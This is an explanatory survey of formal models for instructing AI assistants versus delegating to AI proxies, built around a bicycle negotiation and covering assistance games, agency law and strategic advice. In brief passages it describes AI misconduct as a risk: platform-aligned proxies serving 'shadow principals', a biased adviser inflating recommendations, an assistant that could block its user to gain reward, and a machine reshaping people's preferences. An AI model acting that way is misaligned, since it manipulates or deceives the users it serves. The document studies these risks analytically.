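# Instructing an AI directly and delegating to an AI proxy: formal models and evidence

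## Two ways of using an AI: telling it what to do and sending it in your place

A person who wants something from somebody else can use an AI system in two ways. Under direct instruction, the person chooses or approves each action, and the AI is an assistant that gives advice or carries out the action. Under delegation, the person tells the AI what they want, and the AI deals with the other side in their place, as a proxy. In both cases, the person whose interests the AI should serve is the principal, and the person or proxy on the other side is the counterparty. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have each studied parts of this, mostly separately, and no standard model covers both arrangements.

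### One bicycle sold twice

Suppose the seller of a used bicycle will accept no less than 60 and the buyer will pay at most 100, and neither knows the other's limit. At a price of 75, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 25. At 90, the seller gains 30 and the buyer gains 10. The two gains add up to 40 whatever the price, and economists call this total the joint surplus.

Suppose first that the buyer asks an AI for advice. The AI looks up what similar bicycles have sold for, estimates that the seller would accept a price in the sixties, and recommends opening at 65. The buyer thinks 65 is rude and offers 70. The seller asks for 85. The AI now recommends 72, but the buyer has come to like the bicycle and offers 78, and the seller agrees. The buyer gains 22 and the seller 18. The AI influenced the haggling only through how the buyer used its advice.

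Now suppose the buyer types one message ("get me this bicycle as cheaply as you can, 100 at the very most, by Friday") and leaves the AI to negotiate. The AI opens at 62, turns down 85 and then 80, and closes at 72, which gives the buyer a gain of 28 and the seller a gain of 12. These numbers are invented, and a proxy could just as easily do worse. If the seller mentions halfway through that the rear wheel is buckled, a buyer haggling in person would decide whether to ask for 15 off or walk away. The buyer's message didn't mention wheels, so the AI has to make that decision itself.

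In game theory, utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for someone. At a price *p* the buyer's utility is 100 − *p* and the seller's is *p* − 60, and both get 0 if there is no sale. These figures count only money. A buyer who hates haggling would also subtract something for the effort, which is one reason to delegate. A strategy is a complete plan that assigns a move to every situation that could come up, including the ones that never do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

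Suppose the bicycle sale is reduced to a single move and both sides know both limits. Each writes down a number. If the buyer's number is at least as high as the seller's, the bicycle is sold at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no sale. Both writing 75 is an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing their number alone. A buyer who writes less loses the deal and the gain of 25, and a buyer who writes more pays more. The same reasoning applies to the seller in reverse. But the argument works equally well for 61, for 99, and for every other price between the limits. There is even an equilibrium in which the buyer writes 50 and the seller writes 110. Neither can then bring about a sale alone without trading at a loss, so the whole gain of 40 is lost.

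So equilibrium reasoning does not determine the price, which depends on patience, skill and each side's beliefs about the other. An AI can affect all three. It can also enlarge the surplus. If the seller could deliver the bicycle at a cost of 3 and the buyer would pay 10 for delivery, including delivery in the deal would raise the total surplus to 47, but only if someone thinks to ask about it.

### The distinction in symbols

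Let a history, *h*, be everything the buyer's side has seen so far: the offers, the messages, the remark about the wheel. Let an action, *a*, be the next thing that reaches the seller. Under direct instruction the buyer's strategy σ assigns an action to each history:

*a* = σ(*h*)

The assistant's advice enters as part of *h*. Under delegation the buyer sends a single instruction, *m*, at the start, and the proxy's rule π turns that instruction and the history into actions:

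*a* = π(*m*, *h*)

The buyer picks *m*. The developer's training and design choices largely determine π.

If the buyer could find an instruction to match every possible strategy, and the proxy followed it faithfully, the buyer would lose nothing by delegating. This is unrealistic even for a short negotiation. If the haggling lasts three rounds and the seller can name any of ten prices in each, there are 10 possible histories after the first round, 100 after the second and 1,000 after the third, or 1,110 in all. A buyer who haggles in person has to answer only the three that actually occur, while an instruction sent in advance has to cover all 1,110. A one-line message does so by leaving nearly everything to π. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in practice. People delegate in short, under-specified language, so along with the authority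 to do a task they hand over considerable discretion about how to do it.

Approval and consultation lie between these two cases. With approval, the AI composes the offer π(*m*, *h*), and the person accepts or blocks it. Approving every step still counts as direct instruction, while approving only the steps the AI flags is closer to delegation. With consultation, the AI acts by itself but asks the person questions at certain points, and each answer replaces *m* with a fuller instruction.

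Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, divide this middle ground by the user's role, from least to most AI autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. In the bicycle sale, an operator writes every offer and asks the AI for help when stuck. A collaborator might leave the messages to the AI but keep control of the price. A consultant lets the AI negotiate and answers when it asks whether a buckled wheel is acceptable. An approver hears from the AI only when it is stuck or about to do something risky, such as paying more than 85, and an observer can only watch. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, since even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scale alongside an older one from Morris and colleagues,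 which confusingly uses "consultant" for an AI that waits for a human to call on it.

A single scale also hides differences within a level. At least four things can vary from one arrangement to another:

1. Who knows the preferences. The buyer knows that a buckled wheel is tolerable and a pink frame is not. An assistant can learn this along the way, and assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share one goal that only the person knows at the start, model that learning. A proxy that never asks has the original message and whatever it can infer.
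2. Who takes the last step. Somebody has to send the offer that binds the buyer, and an AI that drafts the message leaves that to the buyer, while an AI with the buyer's payment details need not.
3. What the counterparty can see. The seller may have no idea that an AI is involved, may know it, or may even know its instructions. A seller who knew that the message allowed 100 would have little reason to accept 72.
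4. When the person can still intervene. This may be before each offer, before payment, or not at all. Feng and colleagues note that a user in the consultant's role can pause the agent and ask for changes but may have no way to take over. Nor is a right to intervene worth much to someone who does not notice the problem: the 73 experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed considered the more severe failures harder to notice. Those are users' impressions of failures, and a test of detection might come out differently.

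### Who faces whom

The counterparty has the same choice between an assistant and a proxy, which gives three basic pairings. In the first, two people deal with each other. Either may have an assistant, but each still responds to moves the other person chose.

In the second, a proxy deals with a person, so one side's instruction is fixed while the other side can adapt. A seller who notices that the buyer's proxy raises its offer by 5 after every refusal can keep refusing.

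When two proxies negotiate with each other, neither person does anything after the start, and the price depends on the two instructions and the rules for interpreting them. Suppose the buyer's proxy opens at 60 and goes up by a fixed step each round, the seller's proxy opens at 100 and comes down by a fixed step, and they trade at the midpoint once the offers meet or cross. If both use steps of 5, they meet at 80 after four rounds. If the buyer has ordered steps of 2 and the seller steps of 5, the offers cross in the sixth round, at 72 and 70, and the price is 71. If both have ordered steps of 2 and the deadline is eight rounds, the offers end at 76 and 84, and two people who could have shared 40 get nothing, even though both proxies followed their instructions. Models of this pairing, in which only the proxies act and the people receive the payoffs, are called delegation games.

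Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, expect whole markets to be affected when consumers' buy-bots deal with vendors' sell-bots. They argue that one-to-one bargaining may replace competition among many buyers and sellers in setting prices, and that better bots may favour those who can afford them. They also think the effects depend too much on the particular market to forecast reliably.

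### Three origins

The oldest economic treatment of delegation is the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party relies on another whose goals differ from its own and whose conduct it can only partly observe. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) traces the theory to papers from the 1970s, including those by Stephen Ross (1973) and by Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976). The resulting losses are called agency costs, and they include what the principal spends on structuring and monitoring the agent's work. Closer monitoring reduces the damage from diverging goals but uses up the time that delegation was supposed to save.

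Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose aims may shape an AI agent that appears to serve only its user. If a marketplace supplies the buyer's proxy and takes 5 per cent of the price, it earns 0.40 more from a sale at 80 than from one at 72, while the buyer pays 8 more. A shadow principal can therefore cost the user far more than it gains, and the user may never find out because they see only the final price.

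*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. The *Restatement* defines agency as a relationship in which two persons agree that one, the agent, will act for the other, the principal, who keeps control over what the agent does. The agent owes the principal loyalty and care. Agency law also protects the counterparty, the third party who deals with the agent, because nobody would deal with agents if principals could keep the good contracts and disown the bad ones.

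Two ideas from agency law apply directly to proxies. The first is implied authority. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning, with no other instructions. The assistant pays 150 for a courier when others charged 100 and 75. The legal test is whether the assistant could reasonably believe that the instruction covered this choice, and given the urgency, it probably did. The proxy faced with a buckled wheel must also make a choice that its instructions left open. The second idea is that the agent's obligations depend on what the third party knows about the principal. The principal may be disclosed, unidentified (the seller knows that there is one but not who) or undisclosed. In the last two cases the agent is legally a party to the contract, which gives the seller someone to rely on and the agent a reason to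 disclose who the principal is.

That remedy fails when the agent is a program. Software cannot consent to a relationship, and the threat of liability does not deter it, so Desai and Riedl reject the view that AI agents are agents in the legal sense. They instead treat the law as a list of harms to prevent by engineering, partly through the interfaces that let outside software send requests to a company's systems. Kolt is less confident, and argues that monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that make opaque decisions very quickly, so new legal and technical infrastructure is necessary. The bicycle example suggests that both have a point, since a payment interface can block any charge above 100 more dependably than a human agent would, but cannot detect whether the buyer minds about the wheel. The company that deploys a program can still be liable for it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal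 rejected Air Canada's defence that it was not liable for information from its agents, after the airline's customer-service software had promised a price that the airline did not want to offer.

Human-computer interaction research came to the subject through remotely controlled machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and introduced a ten-level scale of automation, from the human doing everything to the computer doing everything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) split the scale by function, so that a system can have a different level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An AI that searches every bicycle listing in the city unaided but leaves the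 offer to the buyer has a high level for gathering information and a low level for choosing an action. Such scales now serve other purposes too. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, adopts Feng and colleagues' five roles to grade the risk of companies' own agents.

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) surveyed Americans about 100 tasks, offering four degrees of delegation from "human only" to "AI only". The most popular answer was that the human should lead and the AI assist, and the average response did not favour full automation for any task. Delegation has since become more common, at least among programmers. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which users delegated a task to the company's coding agent in 27 per cent of interactions in January 2025 and 39 per cent that August.

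In two classic public debates in 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued over whether people should want to delegate tasks to software agents. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects and get immediate, reversible results. He argued that users who can see and predict what a system does can take responsibility for it. In the published excerpts, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), he shows a chart of 4,700 juvenile justice cases. Some unexpected lines across the chart looked like a bug but turned out to be a batch of drug arrests from a single day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to look for everything an eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

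Maes replied that people delegate when they have too much to do, however good the tools are. Even if a car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, Maes would still take it to a mechanic. The panel statement in Maes, Shneiderman and Miller (1997), *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*, was blunter: "direct manipulation will have to give way to some form of delegation". On stage, Maes called the two approaches complementary and attributed much of the disagreement to Shneiderman designing for trained users with well-organised data while Maes designed for untrained users on an unorganised web. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software beneath the interface as long as users could predict what it would do.

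Most of the examples on both sides involved one person and a mass of information, but in Kasbah, a marketplace from Maes's laboratory, a user's agent bargained with other people or their agents. A user could tell an agent to sell a U2 album within two months, ask 12 dollars at first, go no lower than 9, and hold the price until close to the deadline. About 200 people had tested Kasbah, and the laboratory was setting up a trial for 15,000 at MIT. Unlike a film browser, a Kasbah agent needed to keep its user's preferences private, because a seller could lose up to 3 dollars if a buyer's agent found out the minimum price.

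## Direct instruction as a cooperative game between a person and an assistant

A Kasbah agent had to hide its user's minimum price from everyone it bargained with. People instructing their own assistant have the opposite problem, because the assistant is more useful the more it knows about what they want, and they can seldom put all of that into words. Assistance games model this situation.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published an early version of this model in *A decision-theoretic model of assistance* (2014). Their assistant infers a person's hidden goal from their behaviour, but the model treats the person as part of the environment, so they have no incentive to teach the assistant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a second player. Its model, later called an "assistance game", was named after inverse reinforcement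 learning, a family of methods for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour.

### The definition

An assistance game has these parts:

- states of the world, *s*, such as which blocks are standing or which messages the two have exchanged;
- a set of actions *x* for the person and a set of actions *y* for the assistant;
- a transition rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *x*, *y*), which gives the probability of each next state *s*′;
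- a reward *R*(*s*, *x*, *y*; θ), which both players receive, where θ stands for what the person wants and only the person observes it;
- a starting distribution over *s* and θ, which both players know and which serves as the assistant's prior belief about θ;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At each step, both players act and receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. The person's choices can depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far, while the assistant's can depend only on what has happened. Because the players share the same reward, the best pair of strategies for both is the one with the highest expected total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some best pair, both players need to consider only the current state and the assistant's current belief about θ. A single imaginary planner could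 therefore solve the game, though this still takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and relaxed the assumption that the person acts rationally.

This definition doesn't require the person to approve each of the assistant's actions. Strictly, direct instruction is the special case where the assistant can only advise or take steps the person has chosen. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) models the advice-only case. Its assistant is unsure of the person's biases as well as their goals, because the biases affect what the person does with the advice. In other versions, the assistant works alongside the person, who corrects it. In both cases the person keeps acting throughout the game, unlike a principal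 who sends a proxy one message and waits.

### Instructions as evidence

Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that machines should learn what people want from their behaviour, including commands, requests and even inaction. Suppose a buyer wants a bicycle either for commuting or for restoring as a hobby, and the assistant considers the two equally likely. The buyer tells it to ask a seller whether the wheels are straight. If 80 per cent of commuters and 20 per cent of restorers would give that instruction, the probability that this buyer is a commuter rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The assistant sends the question as instructed. It also has a reason to move a rusty 1970s frame down the list, although the buyer didn't ask it to.

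The same invented case shows why asking a question can help. Suppose a sound city bicycle is worth 10 to a commuter and 2 to a restorer, and the rusty frame is worth 0 to the commuter and 10 to the restorer. Before the instruction, recommending the city bicycle yields 6 on average and recommending the frame yields 5. A question that revealed whether the person is a commuter or a restorer would raise the average to 10, so it is worth 4. After the instruction, recommending the city bicycle yields 8.4 on average, so the same question is worth only 1.6, which may be less than the bother of answering it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a language-model assistant that compares a question's value with the burden of answering it before every question.

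Instructions are often ambiguous until one looks at what the speaker is doing. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) used a puzzle in which a player collecting gems behind locked doors asks a helper to pass the red key, though there are several. Their assistant infers which joint plans would explain both the player's movements and the request, then fetches the key those plans require. An assistant that took the request literally might fetch any of the red keys. In this puzzle and in a simulated household, the method outperformed both literal instruction-following and inference from movements alone, and its guesses came close to those of human raters.

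### Paperclips and staples

The person's side of the game is less obvious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate it with a person who needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth *t* to this person and a staple is worth 1 − *t*. The assistant considers every value of *t* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant sees this and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

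Someone working alone would compare 2*t* for two paperclips, 1 for one of each and 2(1 − *t*) for two staples. Two paperclips are best when *t* is above 0.5 and two staples when it is below. All three choices tie at 0.5, the only point where making one of each is reasonable.

With an assistant watching, the first move also determines the second. Suppose the assistant answers paperclips with paperclips, staples with staples, and one of each with 50 of each:

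| Person makes | Assistant then makes | Total value | Value at *t* = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92*t* | 45.08 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51.00 |
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − *t*) | 46.92 |

Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − *t*), which means *t* > 41/92 (about 0.446). It is better than making two paperclips when 51 > 92*t*, which means *t* < 51/92 (about 0.554). Between those values, the person should make one of each. At *t* = 0.49, making one of each instead of two staples lowers the value of the person's own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the assistant's by 4.10.

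The assistant's replies must also be the best ones given how the person now behaves. After the assistant sees one paperclip and one staple, *t* must be between 0.446 and 0.554, with an average of 0.5, so 50 of each is worth 50 and 90 of either item is worth 45 on average. After it sees two paperclips, *t* must be above 0.554, with an average of about 0.777, so 90 paperclips are worth about 70 on average and 50 of each is worth only 50. The same reasoning applies after two staples. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

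An assistant that could read *t* directly would make 50 of each over a slightly wider range, from 0.444 to 0.556. Near the edges of that range, the person would lose more by making one of each as a signal than they would gain from the assistant's better reply. Averaged over all values of *t*, the total is 69.00 if the person works as though alone, 69.27 if they teach, and 69.28 if the assistant knows *t* from the start. Teaching therefore recovers nearly all the value lost when the assistant doesn't know *t*, although that loss is small in this example.

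Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid from demonstrations, with 500 randomly drawn goals and no human participants. A demonstrator who heads straight for the most rewarding spot and stays there shows the robot little else. Demonstrators who toured several good spots taught it more and did better on every measure. The theory predicts that experienced users will drift towards teaching, which is a problem for any system designed on the assumption that they won't.

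Misreading the person in either direction is harmful. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives a block-building case with two possible target shapes. At a certain point, the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape and places a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is acting as though alone calculates that someone who wanted the second shape would have made this move half the time. If its prior probability for the first shape was *b*, its updated probability is 2*b*/(1 + *b*). A prior of 0.3 rises to only 0.46, so the robot puts its next block on top, which completes the wrong shape. Placing a block on top first would not have helped the person either. If the robot's prior is below one third, no move by the person can prevent the mistake.

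A robot that expects to be taught assumes that a person who wants the second shape will place the block on top, because that move is unambiguous. It therefore takes a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, for a certain class of such games, a robot that reasons this way identifies the goal in a single step. But it gets the goal wrong when a person who wants the second shape puts a block at the side without much thought. They reply that such a robot responds more to what the person does, and so leaves them more control, regardless of how accurate its model of the person is. That seems right for someone who knows how the robot will interpret their moves.

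### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with very few possible goals, fewer than 20 in the earlier work that *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) surveys. The game in that paper has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. Only the person knows which house to build, but both the person and the assistant can move, place blocks and break them. The pair earns a point for each correct placement or removal and loses a point for each wrong one.

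PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method, failed at this. An assistant that doesn't know the goal places most of its early blocks wrongly, so it mainly learned that placing blocks loses points and built almost nothing. The best of several adjusted versions built only 7 per cent of the house. Some versions rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which Laidlaw and colleagues warn could be dangerous because such an assistant may gain by keeping the person from building.

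Their method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. That search requires knowing what each move is worth and what happens next, and both depend on the hidden goal in an assistance game. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and uses those predictions in its search. When paired with a simulated person, it built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

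The choice of simulated person mattered a good deal. Models that assumed people build near-optimally finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent in that time. Models that only imitated recordings of five people built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning came close to the human pace, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final assistant.

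In the test with real people, each participant built the same house five times: once for practice and then, in random order, once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and once with an actual human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed other blocks with the same mistake, which nobody had programmed it to do.

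This is good evidence that the framework can handle a large space of goals, but weaker evidence about assistants in general. The participants had a definite house to build, and a computer could score every block, whereas few people who ask for help with a letter could say in advance which words are correct. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their assistant with one trained fully on human approval ratings, the usual method for chatbots, because single moves such as a step to the left are hard to rate. They suggest extending their method to chatbots by treating messages as actions and having a second language model, which knows the task, judge the result. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling its user, as long as it could not fool the judge.

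### Learning to assist over many rounds

AssistanceZero works in practice but comes without a guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for a simpler game that the same person and assistant play *T* times. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round, but the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. The two start without a common language, so they must also learn what the person's actions mean.

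The yardstick is the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight, one that tells the person how to act on each preference and one that tells the assistant how to answer each action. Assistance regret is a fraction α of what that pair would have earned, minus what the players did earn:

regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair) − (reward earned)

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning procedures for both players. With α = 1 − 1/*e* (about 0.632), regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than *T* to the power ¾, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and halving the bound on it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a codebook that links sequences of the person's actions to rules for the assistant, the exponent falls to ½, and halving the bound takes only four times as many rounds.

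A guaranteed fraction of 0.632 is modest. If the best pair of rules would average 0.8 per round, the guarantee approaches only about 0.51. The limit is computational. With 20 possible preferences and three actions for each player, there are about 94 billion pairs of rules. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Particular games may be much easier.

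The guarantee also requires the person to compute good joint rules from all past preferences and change them only rarely, while the assistant adapts quickly and can use any of a broad class of standard learning methods. Few users would compute such rules, but the division of labour is sensible because an assistant can hardly learn what someone's habits mean if those habits keep changing.

### What happens when the seller responds

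All these results assume that the person knows what they want. In the first haggle over the bicycle, the buyer came to like it and paid 78, despite advice to offer 72. The standard definition cannot represent this change because θ is fixed. *The assistive multi-armed bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) relaxes the assumption by modelling a person who learns their own preferences by trying things out, while the robot sees what they try but not how much they enjoy it. Russell raises the more awkward possibility that a machine might gradually change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

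The shared goal is also an assumption. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell distinguishes assistance games from the principal-agent problem because a robot, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own. An assistant supplied by a marketplace that takes 5 per cent of the price does not fit that description. Teaching it the buyer's preferences will not fix this, because it may know exactly what the buyer wants and still recommend paying 80.

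The seller is even harder to fit into the model. Extensions with several people exist, but they concern whom the assistant should serve, and the buyer's assistant is not supposed to serve the seller. In the basic game only the person and the assistant act, so the seller has to be modeled as part of the environment, in the transition rule *T*. This is harmless when, for example, the seller is a shop with fixed prices that responds to every customer in the same way.

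But suppose the assistant estimates an 80 per cent chance that the seller's limit is 60 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 78. The buyer's limit is still 100. The assistant treats the seller as part of the environment and recommends offering 70, then 80 if the seller refuses. It expects the buyer to gain 30 if the seller's limit is 60 and 20 if it is 78, an average of 28. Offering 80 at once would gain 20.

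If the seller, whose limit is in fact 60, finds out about this plan, the seller will refuse 70, because accepting it yields a gain of 10 and waiting for 80 yields 20. The buyer then pays 80 whatever the seller's limit, gains 20 instead of the expected 28, and learns nothing from the refusal. Rewriting *T* so that this seller always refuses 70 doesn't solve the problem, because *T* has to stay the same whatever plan the buyer's side adopts, and the seller refuses because of the plan.

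The presence of a seller also changes how a buyer can teach the assistant. The person in the paperclip example could signal with a visible action because nobody else was looking. A buyer who opens at 85 to show the assistant how much this bicycle matters also shows the seller. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the assistance game as a signalling game (one player sends a message and another acts on it) in which the receiver tries to maximise the sender's utility. The seller receives the same signal but does not have that aim. A private message to the assistant avoids the problem only if the assistant's offers don't reveal its contents.

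The model also gives the wrong value for giving up options. Suppose the buyer can visibly forbid the assistant to go above 70. In an assistance game this can never help, because the best plan from a shorter list cannot beat the best plan from a longer one. Here it lowers the expected gain from 28 to 24. Against a seller who knows the original plan, however, it raises the gain from 20 to 24. A seller with a limit of 60 now accepts 70, since no better offer will follow, and the buyer loses the sale only if the limit is 78, which happens one time in five.

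## When to keep the decision and when to hand it over

A marketplace's AI that earns more when its user spends more has a different goal from its user, but it may have much more information. The user can get the AI's advice and then decide, or let the AI decide. In the standard economic model of this choice, letting the AI decide is better for the user unless their goals are far apart.

### Advice from an interested adviser

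Suppose a buyer plans to spend between 1,000 and 2,000 on an electric bicycle. The right amount depends on prices and repair records that the marketplace's AI has studied and the buyer hasn't. Every amount in the range is equally likely to be right. The AI does best if the buyer spends 100 more than the right amount. With the range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, let *s* be the right amount, *a* the amount spent and *b* the AI's bias, here 0.1. The buyer's loss is the squared error (*a* − *s*)², and the AI's is (*a* − *s* − *b*)². The buyer and the AI both know all of this except *s*, which only the AI knows.

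This is the textbook case of the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An informed adviser sends a message that the listener can't check and that doesn't directly affect either one's payoff. The adviser can't credibly give precise advice. If the buyer trusted the AI's figure, the AI would say 1,400 when 1,300 was right. A buyer who expected this would subtract 100, the AI would then add 200, and so on. In equilibrium, the buyer learns only which of several intervals contains *s*.

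With a bias of 0.1, there can be two intervals. The AI says "low" if the right amount is below 1,300 and "high" if it is above. The buyer then chooses the middle of the interval, 1,150 or 1,650. If the right amount is exactly 1,300, the AI's favourite figure is 1,400, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages. For any other amount, it prefers to send the accurate message.

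In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) derives the general condition that each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one before, as with the lengths of 300 and 700 here. For *N* intervals to fit, 2*bN*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1. A bias of 0.1 therefore allows two intervals but not three, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, in which case the message carries no information.

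The loss follows from the lengths. Guessing the middle of an interval of length *w* gives an average squared error of *w*²/12, and *s* falls in that interval with probability *w*, so the total loss is the sum of *w*³/12 over all the intervals. Because the lengths rise in steps of 4*b* and add up to 1, this works out as

loss from advice = 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

For *b* = 0.1 and *N* = 2, the loss with advice is 0.0208 + 0.0100, or about 0.031. If the buyer hands over the decision, the AI always spends *s* + *b* and the loss is *b*², or 0.01. In money, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 100 under delegation and about 176 with advice.

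The formula also shows why delegation is better in this model whenever advice can be informative. Informative advice needs at least two intervals, so *N*² − 1 is at least 3, and the second term alone is at least *b*², the loss from delegating. The first term makes the loss from keeping the decision larger still. A buyer who keeps the decision can correct for the bias on average, but the correction makes the advice vaguer.

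At *b* = 0.3, advice is useless and the buyer can do no better than spend 1,500, for a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegation gives a loss of 0.09, so keeping the decision is now better. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.289. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows under more general assumptions that delegation beats advice unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the principal's uncertainty.

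### Limits set in advance and vetoes used afterwards

Handing over the decision need not mean handing over all of it. In Bengt Holmström's theory of delegation, from the late 1970s, the principal specifies a set of permitted actions and the agent picks one. The bicycle buyer could set a spending limit. The best one here is 1 − *b*, which is 1,900 for a bias of 0.1. It changes the outcome only when the right amount is above 1,800. In those cases the AI would have overspent by 100, and with the limit it spends 1,900, which is wrong by 100 at most and often by less. The average loss falls to *b*² − 4*b*³/3:

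| Bias *b* | Intervals | Advice | Full delegation | Delegation with the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.0065 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

With a limit, delegation remains better than deciding alone until the bias reaches 0.5, but only if the buyer keeps to the limit. As Wolitzky points out, someone who merely listens to advice can't commit to a rule for acting on it, and the gain from delegation comes from that commitment.

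Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent that expects vetoes will shape its proposals to get past them, so the proposals again reveal less about what the agent knows. A limit announced in advance doesn't distort the agent's choices below it in this way.

There are also ways to improve advice. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, showed that a channel that sometimes replaces the adviser's message with a random one can make both sides better off. With a bias of 0.1, the loss falls only slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300 at best. With a bias of 0.3, it falls from 0.083 to 0.070 because some information now gets through, but delegation with a limit still does better, at 0.054. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* shows a similar effect when a junior's advice to a minister is filtered by a senior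 official who leans the opposite way. For some degrees of conflict, the filtered advice is better than delegating to the junior.

### Formal and real authority

People who let an AI propose and keep only the approval for themselves may not stay in charge of the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal who knows little about a case will approve whatever a better-informed subordinate suggests, as long as their interests are not too far apart, because choosing something else would probably be worse. This gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

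In their model, the principal finds out which project is best with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. The best project is worth *B* to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, a principal who keeps formal authority can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

Suppose a manager has time to investigate one proposal in ten, the AI is well informed in 80 per cent of cases, and its favourite is worth 60 to the manager where the best project would be worth 100. The manager's own choice goes ahead in 10 per cent of cases and the AI's choice in 72 per cent. In the remaining 18 per cent, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The manager's expected value is therefore 0.10 × 100 + 0.72 × 60 = 53.2. A log of these decisions would show the manager's approval on every project that went ahead.

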